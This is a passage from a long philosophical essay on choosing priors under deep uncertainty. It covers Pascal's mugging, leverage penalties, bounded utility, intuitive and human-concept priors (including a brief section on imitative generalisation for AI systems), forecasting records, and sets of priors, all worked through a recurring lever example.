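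Suppose she uses the priors in the table again, with odd values of *k* standing for lives saved by pressing and even values for lives lost. On the simplicity prior that made "always works" 3 bits shorter, pressing was worth 5/9. Including the hypothesis for *k* = 1 hardly changes this. Including *k* = 2 lowers it to about −2 × 10⁶⁹, *k* = 3 raises it to about 9 × 10⁹⁶⁸, and *k* = 4 lowers it to about −5 × 10⁹⁹⁶⁸. Each new hypothesis outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If she ignores hypotheses below some very small probability, her answer depends almost entirely on the ones just above that cutoff.

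Most far-fetched hypotheses don't involve such enormous effects, and she could add thousands of those without changing the total much, but there are always more hypotheses that do involve enormous effects.

### Heavy-tailed futures

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on program length. He considers people who value all lives equally, wherever and whenever they occur, and rank their options by expected total value. He sets aside infinitely good or bad outcomes.

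One of his examples is the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. It has a value of 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches about 0.69. But the sum can approach any number if the terms are added in a different order. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value. If there is any chance that somebody will play it for real stakes in the future, the future as a whole has no expected value either. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, because people may know that nobody will ever play the game.

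His stronger argument uses a model of how humanity might spread. Suppose people live in many settlements, so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement sometimes founds a new one and sometimes dies out, and is at least as likely to do the former. The total value of the future depends on how many settlements there are and how long they last, and the average life in them may be good or bad. When the two rates are equal, the probability density of a total value *v* is, for large values,

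*a* / (|*v*|√|*v*|),

where *a* is a constant. The probability of exceeding some large value then shrinks only with the square root of that value, so a threshold 100 times higher is only 10 times harder to reach. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The good futures contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so their sum is undefined.

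The model could easily be wrong. Expansion may have to stop at some point, or a single physical event may be able to destroy every settlement. But if the agent gives the model any positive probability, her expected value for the whole future is undefined. This is true even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, because the sum would still have an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part.

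On this view, we can't use expected value to conclude that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical prospects are equally good. Wilkinson considers this absurd and proposes an extension of expected value theory to avoid it.

An agent might try to avoid this problem more simply by comparing her options within each possible future, so that whatever they have in common cancels out. That would work for the child if the rest of history went the same way whether or not she saved him or her. But saving a child changes who is born later, so the two histories soon differ in almost every detail. She could also assign probability 0 to endless growth, but then she would be claiming to know more about physics than anyone does.

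### Accepting the gamble

Someone who trusts her prior and her values could pay the stranger. In a dialogue in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), Satan offers Pascal a one-in-a-googolplex chance of creating a thousand googolplex happy planets. In exchange, everyone on Earth will almost certainly suffer repeated fifty-year periods of terrible pain. Pascal calculates the expected value and finds the offer amazing.

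Kosonen also explains how someone could exploit an agent like this. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the game saves 2ⁿ lives if this takes *n* tosses. Each possible *n* adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected number of lives saved, so the expected number is infinite. A better version of the game saves 2ⁿ + 1 lives instead.

Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the better version. Once she learns her result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game, because any finite number of lives is less than an infinite expectation. She can foresee this, and she knows that the better version is better however the coin falls. So she pays $50 in advance to keep her ticket and receive no more offers, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing every trade. This resembles a Dutch book, but her probabilities obey the axioms, and the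 problem arises because she sets no upper limit on value.

### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. An agent who doesn't know which person she is should therefore assign a probability of only about 1/N to being the one who decides. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It amounts to applying the principle of indifference to the question of which person one is.

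With the penalty added, the hypothesis that paying saves N lives has a prior of 2⁻ᶜ/(*k*²N). Multiplying by N gives 2⁻ᶜ/*k*² expected lives saved. The sum over every *k* is about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ lives, so the agent keeps her $5. She also needs the complexity penalty, because without it promises to save N lives, N + 1 lives, N + 2 lives and so on would each contribute one expected life, and the total would again be infinite.

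Yudkowsky's main objection is that this agent may be unable to learn that she can do a great deal of good. Suppose she refuses to pay, and the stranger opens a burning gap in the sky to prove his powers. If he promised to save a googolplex of lives, she would need on the order of a googol bits of evidence to believe him. Her eyes might supply a million bits a second, which is only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century, so she must remain certain that he won't save those people. She must also reject a simple theory of dark energy that fits every astronomical observation if the theory implies that humanity could one day create a googolplex of people. This objection is strong, because the amount of good people could do if a theory were true seems a poor reason to think it false.

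The penalty causes no such trouble on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived might determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which anyone can get by looking around a room.

Even the agent under the burning sky might act sensibly. Suppose the gap is a billion times more likely to appear if the stranger is telling the truth. This raises her probability from 1/N to 10⁹/N, so paying now saves a billion lives in expectation, and she pays. Her decision depends on how good his evidence is, not on how many lives he promised. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, since she hands over the money while almost certain that it will achieve nothing. He would prefer her to reconsider whether the stranger's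 story deserved such a tiny prior. That is sensible advice for people, who can't work out everything their assumptions imply, but it doesn't settle what the prior should have been, and Yudkowsky himself calls the problem "wide-open".

The penalty also depends on many people being affected. If the stranger threatens to make one person suffer for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, there is no large group of affected people that the agent was more likely to belong to. To apply Hanson's argument here, we would have to count years or moments of life instead of people.

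*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, defends extreme confidence that the stranger is lying or mistaken. But it concedes that an agent whose prior penalises large effects may still take some long shots, depending on how steep the penalty is. If the probability of saving N lives fell only in proportion to 1/√N, the expected number of lives saved would still grow without limit as N increased.

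The speed prior contains a similar penalty. If a program has to simulate every life, N lives take at least N steps, which divides the program's weight by at least N. But the penalty applies to large worlds even if the agent can't affect them, so an agent using the speed prior would have some reason to think that distant galaxies are only lights on a backdrop.

### Limits on value

An agent could keep her prior and put a limit on her utility. De Blanc thinks this may be the simplest solution, since expected utility then always converges. If no outcome can be worth more than saving 10²⁰ lives, all the hypotheses in the table together add less than a billionth of a life to the value of paying. But the limit has to be fairly low. If it were 10⁴⁰ lives, the hypotheses would add billions of lives, and she would pay.

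Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require bounded utility, but finds the ethical consequences of bounded utility hard to accept. Suppose the utility of saving *n* billion lives is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Saving ten billion people for certain has a utility of about 0.99902, while a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number has an expected utility below 0.999. The agent should therefore choose to save ten billion for certain over a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion.

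A limit on the total value of the world can also make an agent's choices depend on ancient history. In another of Kosonen's examples, one option creates many happy lives if humanity's past was great, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre. The agent thinks the past was probably great, but if it was, the world is already near the limit and more happy lives add very little value. She may therefore prefer a small chance of creating a few lives to a large chance of creating many.

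Bounded utility deals with the stranger, the funnel and Wilkinson's heavy tails together, more neatly than any change to the simplicity prior does. But it works by changing what the agent cares about, so someone who believes that each additional life matters as much as the last would have to give up that belief to adopt it.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The agent could also keep her prior and her values but disregard anything too improbable. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game, proposed this as a solution to it, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In the simplest version that Kosonen describes, the agent assumes that outcomes below some probability threshold won't happen, then maximises expected utility as usual. In another version, she considers such outcomes only to break ties.

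With a threshold of one in a million, she can ignore the stranger. But what else she ignores depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose pressing the lever has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal accident. If she distinguishes 2,000 equally likely ways for the accident to happen, each has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so she ignores them all. The threshold was meant to make her decisions less arbitrary, but it also faces the problem of multiple partitions.

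Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble when risks are repeated. Suppose each press of a button has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing someone. An agent who ignores chances that small can disregard the danger every time she presses it, but after two million presses, the probability that someone has died is about 63%. Kosonen also considers whether others could exploit such an agent through a series of trades, and concludes that one form of this objection is a difficult challenge.

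In Wilkinson's model, an agent ignores the most extreme values at each end of the distribution whose combined probability falls below her threshold. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the future then has a finite expected value, but lowering the threshold from one in a million to one in ten million makes this value about ten times as large. Two agents with the same prior and values could therefore disagree about whether to help people alive today or work on the far future, just because they chose different thresholds.

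## Should an agent favour hypotheses that people find intuitive?

Most people would refuse the stranger's offer without measuring a program or choosing a probability threshold, because they find his story absurd. An agent could build that reaction into her prior by favouring hypotheses that people find intuitive. In the lever case, most people who had seen three good presses would probably find "it always works" more natural than "it works three times, then harms". If the first seems more than three times as plausible to her as the second, she should press again.

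### Three kinds of intuitive prior

People who recommend an intuitive prior may mean quite different things by it. An agent could:

- use judgements of plausibility directly as her probabilities, so that a hypothesis that seems five times as plausible as another gets five times the weight;
- weight hypotheses by length, as Solomonoff did, but measure the length in human concepts, or with a human brain as the reference machine;
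- build a common-sense prior from ordinary experience, such as how much good her past actions did.

Priors based on simplicity and priors based on experience can favour different hypotheses. Suppose a cup has moved overnight. "A ghost moved it" is a short English sentence, so a prior based on the length of English sentences gives it a good deal of weight, though most adults would judge it implausible. A prior based on experience would favour whatever usually moves cups in that house, perhaps a cat.

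### Learning from ordinary experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a common-sense prior in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued against donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the result as the expected value of a donation. He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. With the same formula, the restaurants would score 3.97 and 4.70.

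For actions, Karnofsky supposes that an agent's experience suggests a normal distribution (a bell curve) of values, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in this estimate has a standard deviation of *s*. Bayes' rule gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Since the prior mean is 0, the adjusted value is

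X / (1 + *s*²).

| Estimated value | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

An action with a fairly careful estimate of 2 is therefore about ten times as good as one with a wild estimate of 10. When the error is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is highest when X is 1 and then falls towards 0 as X grows. Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging and concludes that the stranger's claim should count for less the more people he says he will affect.

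This result matches common sense, but it depends mostly on the shape of the prior. On Karnofsky's normal distribution, the probability that an action is worth more than 10 is below 1 in 10²³, so an agent who uses it has practically ruled out enormous effects before the stranger speaks. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits the mugging. If the prior had tails as heavy as those in Wilkinson's model of future settlements, the adjusted value would grow roughly with the square root of X, and a bigger promise would again be a better reason to pay.

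The spread of the prior also matters. Another commenter, David Barry, started with a rough estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was better than 95% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the prior estimate for a typical charity is about $4,500 per life. If they differ by a factor of only 10, it is about $260. Barry thought that a disagreement about the spread might explain why GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended different charities.

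Karnofsky doesn't think a formula can usually settle such questions. The right comparison for a deworming charity might be other deworming charities, health charities or everything people do for others, and nobody has the figures. He believes his brain draws on many such comparisons at once, and that he would lose accuracy if he counted only those he could name and justify. He concedes that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him, read the post as a practical warning that explicit calculations are often less reliable than heuristics and intuition, even if maximising expected value is the right goal.

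So a prior that was supposed to come from experience rests largely on gut judgement. Some of Karnofsky's reasons for his own prior are also doubtful. He says an optimistic prior would mean giving to secretive charities, which seems to violate common sense. Here he is judging a belief by the behaviour it implies, which Clifton and DiGiovanni object to in other cases.

The agent also can't learn from experience what standard deviation to use for remote effects, since she has never observed any. If she chose 100 instead of 1, the wild estimate of 10 would shrink only to 9.9.

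### What people find plausible

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how well people's expectations match the world. They asked people to predict a total from a single figure, such as how long a man would live, given his present age, or how much a film would earn, given its takings so far. The median answers were mostly close to what Bayes' rule gives for an agent whose prior is the actual distribution of life spans or film earnings. People did less well with the reigns of pharaohs, which they somewhat overestimated.

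Someone who knew nothing about life spans might use the logarithmic prior that Jaynes recommends for an unknown scale. If she is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, she should then double his present age to get her median prediction. She would expect a man of 18 to die at 36 and a man of 78 to live to 156. Ordinary people do much better because they know roughly how long people live. (Michael Mozer and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that the median of many answers can be accurate even if each person remembers only a few cases.)

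In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked people to diagnose imaginary aliens with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease or by two separate diseases. When nothing else separated the explanations, people preferred the single disease. When Lombrozo told them how common the diseases were, they did choose the pair, but only when the evidence for it was disproportionately strong. Suppose two diseases, each causing one symptom, independently affect one alien in ten, and a third disease that causes both symptoms affects one in 200. The pair then has a probability of 1 in 100, twice that of the single disease. People who still chose the single disease would be relying on simplicity when they should have relied on the figures.

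A more recent set of preregistered experiments, *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured the strength of such a preference. Participants saw two shapes, representing flower beds, and ten dots, representing seeds from a flower in one of the beds. They had to say which bed the flower was in. In one version, one bed was a single point and the other was a line. A flower in the line could be anywhere along it, so the line could explain many more patterns of seeds. The point is therefore the better guess when the seeds lie equally close to both shapes. Indifference between whole theories penalises flexible theories in the same way.

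The researchers compared people's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian. A score of 0 means a person ignored a feature of complexity, and 1 means she gave it exactly the right weight relative to the weight she gave distance. In a second experiment, they told different people to choose the shape closest to the centre of the dots, which made complexity irrelevant.

| Feature of the more complex shape | Average score when asked where the flower was | Average score when asked which shape was closest |
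|---|---|---|
| More dimensions, as with a line and a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Best-fitting point at the end of the shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Greater length | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Way the shape curves near the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |

About 200 people took part in each experiment, roughly 50 for each pair of shapes. They favoured simplicity even when they had no reason to. Artificial neural networks trained to pick the closest shape showed almost no such preference, while networks trained on the original task learned a preference of about the right strength.

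These results are good evidence that people's sense of plausibility includes a form of Occam's razor, but they also suggest that an agent should adjust that sense before relying on it. Where an ideal Bayesian would halve the odds of a hypothesis because it has an extra dimension, a person with a score of 4.66 would divide them by about 25. People whose scores were further from 1 also tended to be less accurate, most clearly in the version with the point and the line.

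The journal *eLife* published the preprint with its reviews. One reviewer noted that the experiments used only four pairs of shapes, and that judging where some dots came from is closer to perception than to decision-making. The same reviewer was unsure whether the scores showed a real preference for simple shapes. Another doubted that people could calculate some of these penalties while making their judgments. The researchers replied that two of the four penalties vary continuously with the positions of the dots, so the tests were broader than they looked, and that people visibly favoured the simpler shape when both fitted equally well. They agreed that studies with more shapes would be worthwhile. The scores come from judgments about flower beds and may not carry over to judgments about the consequences of a war or a new drug.

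People judge explanations by more than simplicity. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, divide the support for an explanation into several factors that multiply together. One is how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. Another, which they call co-explanation, is how much better it predicts the facts together. Suppose each of two events has a probability of 1/10. If they are independent, both happen with probability 1/100, but if a single plot would produce both or neither, the probability is 1/10. The plot gains a factor of 10 from co-explanation. If it also requires five secret helpers, each with an independent probability of 1/10, it loses a factor of 100,000. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to the gain and too little to the loss.

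People may like simple explanations because they are easy to remember, teach and share, but these qualities don't affect how probable the explanations are.

### Why start from intuition at all?

Since consistency and past success don't determine a prior, an agent has to start from something that seems right to her on reflection. She also relies on what seems right when she rejects a bizarre reference machine or a contrived partition.

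This defends intuitions about principles better than intuitions about particular consequences. DiGiovanni accepts that he has only intuition to rely on when choosing which principles of reasoning to endorse. But a hunch about the distant future is a claim about the world, so he wants some reason to think it tracks the facts before he trusts it. We clearly have such a reason when we sense that an old friend is upset, but not when we sense that larger populations make wars less likely in the twenty-fourth century.

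Intuitions can also reflect experience that no one has written down. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what has changed. If she used only hypotheses and figures that she could state, she would ignore evidence. This is Karnofsky's argument for trusting his intuition, and the everyday predictions support it, at least for things that people encounter often.

Another argument comes from the problem of working out what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which says what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions with whatever mistakes she tends to make. Suppose an observer knows everything a woman would do in every situation, including that she always chooses tea over coffee. The observer could explain her behaviour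 in several ways:

- She likes tea and chooses what she likes.
- She likes coffee and always chooses what she likes least.
- She wants nothing at all and just happens to behave like this.

All of these predict the same behaviour, so further observation can't separate them. A preference for short programs doesn't help much either. A programmer can turn the explanation that she likes tea into the explanation that she likes coffee just by putting a minus sign in front of both her wants and her planner. If this adds 4 bits, the reversed explanation still has 1/16 of the original's weight. The explanation that she wants nothing may be shorter than both, because it has to describe only her behaviour. A full account of a real person's wants and biases would need far more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

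People nevertheless constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Their formal results require a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. They conjecture that the correct explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and give informal arguments for this.

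Even with these limits, this is a strong argument that simplicity alone is not enough. To judge whether her action will leave other people better off, an agent has to work out what they want, and she can hardly do that without the assumptions people normally make. But people's agreement on those assumptions doesn't show that they are true. The rival explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so nobody could have discovered a shared mistake from experience.

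### Measuring simplicity in human terms

The choice of reference machine can reverse a decision, and one way to choose is to rely on human concepts. In *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, Pruss (2026) looks for a language in which to measure the length of hypotheses. He would like its words to match nature's real divisions, but he argues that people discover those divisions through inquiry, so inquiry can't depend on knowing them at the start. The language still needs some limit, because in a language with short descriptions only for fairies, an agent would start out nearly certain that fairies were responsible for everything. Pruss proposes a language that suits human beings as communicators, which in practice means something close to ordinary speech.

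He gives two reasons to expect such a language to lead to the truth. Human nature may require people to place some trust in it, and this trust is justified if a good God who loves the truth created us. A reader who doesn't believe in such a God has only the first reason, which may explain why people trust their concepts but doesn't explain why those concepts would be accurate.

The forum post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* suggests that a person's concepts work like a programming language that experience has adapted to her life. Cooks, for example, need to distinguish boning knives from filleting knives, and prisoners need to distinguish one gang from another. People can quickly call to mind the distinctions they use, so they can easily describe situations that involve them.

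This makes human concepts useful, but a concept can be useful without making the hypotheses that use it more probable. A prisoner has a short word for a rival gang because confusing it with another could get him killed, even if he rarely meets its members. According to the post, people evolved concepts for dealing with other people, and these are unreliable outside social life. A child can follow a story in which Thor makes thunder with a hammer long before she can follow Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, yet the equations can be written as a shorter computer program than Thor can.

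Using a human brain as the reference machine makes the problem worse. In this setup, a person sits in a closed room with an endless notebook. The agent sends her instructions in English, and she writes down what the agent will observe. She counts as a universal computer because she can follow any program by hand. But on this machine, "the witch down the road did it" is a very short program for almost any misfortune, so a simplicity prior would favour it.

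The witch hypothesis loses some of this advantage when the details matter. If the witch could have caused any of a thousand equally likely misfortunes, the hypothesis gives the actual one a probability of 1/1,000, and specifying which one she caused takes about 10 more bits. A theory that predicts many ordinary events exactly will soon become more probable than the witch hypothesis. But a single strange event, or an effect that nobody will observe, may never provide enough details to count against it.

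The lever is a less exotic example of the problem. "It always works" and "it's a trap" are about equally long in English, and the person in the room knows that a good trap works until its victim trusts it. The single short word "trap" therefore expresses in English a hypothesis that needed a counter and an extra instruction in an ordinary programming language.

An agent that favours intuitive hypotheses also risks counting evidence twice, because a person's brain has already learned a lot about the world. Suppose the person in the room has seen the three good presses and the agent then updates on them again. If both use Laplace's rule, the agent ends with a probability of 7/8, the value for six successes, instead of 4/5, the value for three.

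### Human priors for AI systems

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed giving AI systems a human prior. A neural network trained on examples may generalise to new cases in ways no person would find plausible, because it has its own built-in tendencies. To avoid this, Christiano suggested searching for a long text of background assumptions. People, with help from machines, would judge how plausible each candidate text was before seeing the data and how well it predicted the data. Other people would use the best text to predict new cases, and an AI system would learn to imitate them.

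In terms of Bayes' rule, the search looks for a text Z with the highest value of

log P(Z) + log P(data | Z),

where both probabilities come from human judgement. Beth Barnes gave the idea its more common name, imitative generalisation, in 2021. Later that year, a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered the related strategy of having AI systems improve people's own understanding. They worried that training might find better ways of predicting faster than people could come to understand them. The same difficulty faces any agent with a human prior. If the best hypothesis uses concepts that nobody has, people may be unable to say how plausible it is.

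### Whose intuitions?

An agent that uses human intuition must also decide whose to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order in which people are asked questions can also change how they describe their values.

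Some of these differences make sense because people have had different experiences. In an example from the post on human priors, a music fan expects people to be nice but unreliable, while a prisoner expects lies and betrayal but trusts reputations. If both were fully rational, they would see that their outlooks came from different lives, and each would want the other's outlook if they changed places. An agent can therefore ask whose experience most resembles the case in front of her. For the effects of a medicine, she should prefer an experienced doctor's intuitions to a musician's.

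Nobody's experience is close enough to an unprecedented event to settle the matter. The prisoner and the music fan could both offer opinions about a civilisation on another planet, but neither would have a reason to defer to the other. If the agent averaged people's opinions, the result would depend on whom she asked, and perhaps on the order of her questions.

### What forecasters' records show

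Forecasting tests how accurate people's guesses are on difficult questions. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes a December 2017 question on whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and guessed 10%. No country scheduled one, so his Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.5. His average over many questions was about 0.23, and the median forecaster's on the same questions was about 0.32, so people who often know very little still do much better than chance.

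Lewis argues that guesses about remote consequences involve the same kind of thinking as short-term forecasts. Someone trying to predict whether Donald Trump's chief of staff would last through 2019 might read an anonymous report that Trump was unhappy with him. She would have to guess whether the report was accurate, how unhappy Trump was and how often such unhappiness leads to a dismissal. She might also be missing something more important. Lewis thinks guesses about the distant future are harder, but not different in kind, and that people's success at forecasting gives them reason to think such guesses are better than nothing.

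Precise guesses seem to contain some information too. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023), Lewis discusses research in which all groups of forecasters became less accurate when their probabilities were rounded into seven bins. Superforecasters, who have the best records, also lost accuracy when their probabilities were rounded to the nearest 10%. Other forecasters showed no significant loss from this, but Lewis suspects that the loss was too small to detect.

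DiGiovanni doesn't dispute these records, but replies that somebody has to judge how far they carry over and that nobody has checked a forecaster's record on the far future. Decisions about remote effects may also depend on many uncertain quantities at once and on small differences between probabilities. In *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, he describes noticing that a precise number has come to mind and still having no preference, all things considered, between two options.

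A simple model helps to show what is at stake. Suppose a guess about whether an action will do good or harm depends on a chain of *n* inferences. Each has an independent 10% chance of pointing the wrong way, and two errors cancel out. The probability that the final guess points the right way is

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2.

This probability is 90% for one inference, 66% for five, 55% for ten and 51% for twenty. Lewis could fairly say that 51% is better than nothing. But suppose people's intuitions about just one of the ten inferences are biased, and wrong 60% of the time. The probability then falls to about 49%, and the agent would do slightly better by reversing her guess. Someone guessing about the next millennium can't discover such a bias, because they don't receive the regular scores that would reveal it to a forecaster.

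Forecasting records therefore give an agent good reason to use her intuitions on the kinds of questions that forecasters answer, even when she can't fully justify a number. They give her much less reason to rely on a long chain of guesses about remote effects. Some judgements about such effects may be more secure. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, holds that anyone can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make things worse from an impartial point of view, and that an argument which denies this contains an error. This is hard to reject, but few people feel nearly as confident about whether bednets will improve the twenty-third century.

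### What kind of lever is it?

An agent can use program lengths or partitions to assign probabilities to the outcome of the fourth press even if it knows only the lever's record. Intuition is harder to use here, because people judge how plausible a story is by comparing it with things they know, and the lever doesn't yet resemble anything in particular.

If it is the handle of a coffee machine, three good cups might leave her 99% confident of a fourth. Pressing is then worth 4 × 0.99 − 3 = 0.96. If it is part of a gambling machine, she may put the probability of a fourth win at 20%, which makes pressing worth −2.2. If a practical joker built it, three good results may make her more suspicious than one would. Her intuitions are useful in all these cases because they draw on knowledge of coffee, gambling and jokers that isn't in the record of presses.

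Without such a description, people may rely on what the wording suggests. Readers who know philosophical puzzles may expect the fourth press to do harm, because a lever that always works would not make an interesting puzzle. If one thoughtful person assigns a probability of 0.9 to the press working and another assigns 0.6, pressing is worth 0.6 to the first and −0.6 to the second. Neither can point to a program or a partition that the other has overlooked, and an agent who finds both numbers plausible may doubt that she should choose between them.

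## Must an agent settle on a single prior?

An agent who finds several priors plausible could pick one, average them, or keep them all. After three good presses of the lever, indifference over sequences of results gave a probability of 1/2 that the fourth press would work, Laplace's rule gave 4/5, and a simplicity prior gave 8/9. Pressing is worthwhile only if that probability is above 3/4, so how she handles the disagreement can determine whether she presses.

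### Picking one

Subjective Bayesians don't think the conflict between these priors needs to be resolved. On their view, one agent may use 8/9 and press while her neighbour uses 1/2 and doesn't, and neither has made a mistake. More moderate permissive views exclude some priors, such as those that make learning impossible, but still let the agent choose among the rest.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew supports a permissive view by arguing that people may reasonably differ in their attitudes to epistemic risk, the risk of having inaccurate beliefs. A confident prior is very accurate if things turn out as expected and very inaccurate if they don't. Suppose an agent judges a prior by its Brier penalties, giving weight *w* to its best case and 1 − *w* to its worst. If she gives "always works" a probability *b* of at least 1/2, and "works three times, then harms" the rest, her weighted penalty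 is

*w* × 2(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *w*) × 2*b*².

A cautious agent, whose *w* is 1/2 or less, does best with a *b* of 1/2. A bolder agent does best when *b* equals *w*. If her *w* is 0.8, her penalty is 0.32 with a *b* of 0.8 and 0.5 with a *b* of 1/2.

But the two hypotheses play symmetrical roles in this calculation, so the bold agent would do equally well with a probability of 0.2. Her attitude to risk permits her either to press the lever or to leave it alone, and gives her no reason to choose one over the other. In 2005, Roger White objected to permissive views that if the same evidence supports opposite conclusions equally well, careful reasoning seems no better than taking a pill that produces one of the conclusions at random. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines four of White's arguments and finds them unsuccessful. An agent with a prior does respond to evidence, unlike someone who takes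 a pill. At the lever, though, the evidence never separates the two hypotheses, so choosing a prior is uncomfortably close to taking White's pill.

Permissive views are about how many priors are reasonable, not how precise each person's beliefs should be. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities, but adds that this allows different rational agents to have different probabilities.

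### Averaging the candidates

An agent could compromise by averaging the priors, but the result depends on how she groups them. This is the problem of partitions again, applied to priors instead of outcomes. With equal weights, the average of 1/2, 4/5 and 8/9 is about 0.73, so she should leave the lever alone. But two of those figures come from the principle of indifference. If she gives indifference and simplicity equal weight, and splits the weight for indifference between its two versions, the average is about 0.77 and she should press.

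She also has to decide when to average. After three successes, the average of 1/2 and 4/5 is 0.65. If she had instead mixed the two priors equally before the first press, she would now give Laplace's rule twice as much weight as indifference over sequences, because three successes had a probability of 1/4 under that rule and only 1/8 under the other prior. Her probability of success on the fourth press would then be 0.7. Averaging at the start is the consistent Bayesian method, but it requires her to weight the priors before she has any evidence about them, and those weights are themselves a prior.

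Taking the midpoint of a range has a similar problem. Suppose the lever works only if a spring and a catch both hold, the two are independent, and the agent gives each a probability between 0.72 and 1 of holding. The probability that both hold then lies between about 0.52 and 1. The midpoint is 0.76, which is high enough that she should press. If she takes the midpoint for each part first, she gets 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, which is too low to justify pressing.

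In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) agree with earlier critics that it "borders on incoherence" to find precise priors arbitrary and still demand precise weights for them. A defender of averaging can answer that the agent surely finds some candidate priors more plausible than others, and that ignoring this wastes information. DiGiovanni replies that the agent can take such a hunch into account without turning it into an exact number. She might say 0.7 if forced to name a figure, but it doesn't follow that 0.7 is what she believes.

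### Keeping the whole set

The remaining possibility is to represent the agent's beliefs with a set of priors and update each one by Bayes' rule. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers maximality a plausible rule for such an agent. By this rule, she prefers one action to another if and only if it has a higher expected value under every prior in the set, and she may take any action to which she prefers no alternative.

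If her probabilities for the fourth press range from 1/2 to 8/9, the expected value of pressing ranges from −1 to 5/9. Pressing is better than refraining on some of her priors and worse on others, so she has no preference between them and may do either.

This differs from indifference. If she were indifferent between the options, the smallest improvement to one would make her prefer it. Suppose the reward for a good press rises from 1 to 1.1. The expected value of pressing is now 4.1*p* − 3, which ranges from −0.95 to about 0.64. She still prefers neither option, even though she prefers pressing for 1.1 to pressing for 1. The reward would have to exceed 3 for pressing to have positive expected value under every prior in the set.

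Small amounts of evidence don't settle the choice either. A clue that is twice as likely if the lever is safe as if it isn't moves her range to between 2/3 and 16/17, which still includes 3/4. To settle it, she would need a clue more than three times as likely if the lever is safe. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who has no idea whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe less likely, and who still has no idea after learning that a letter in favour of a pause has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000.

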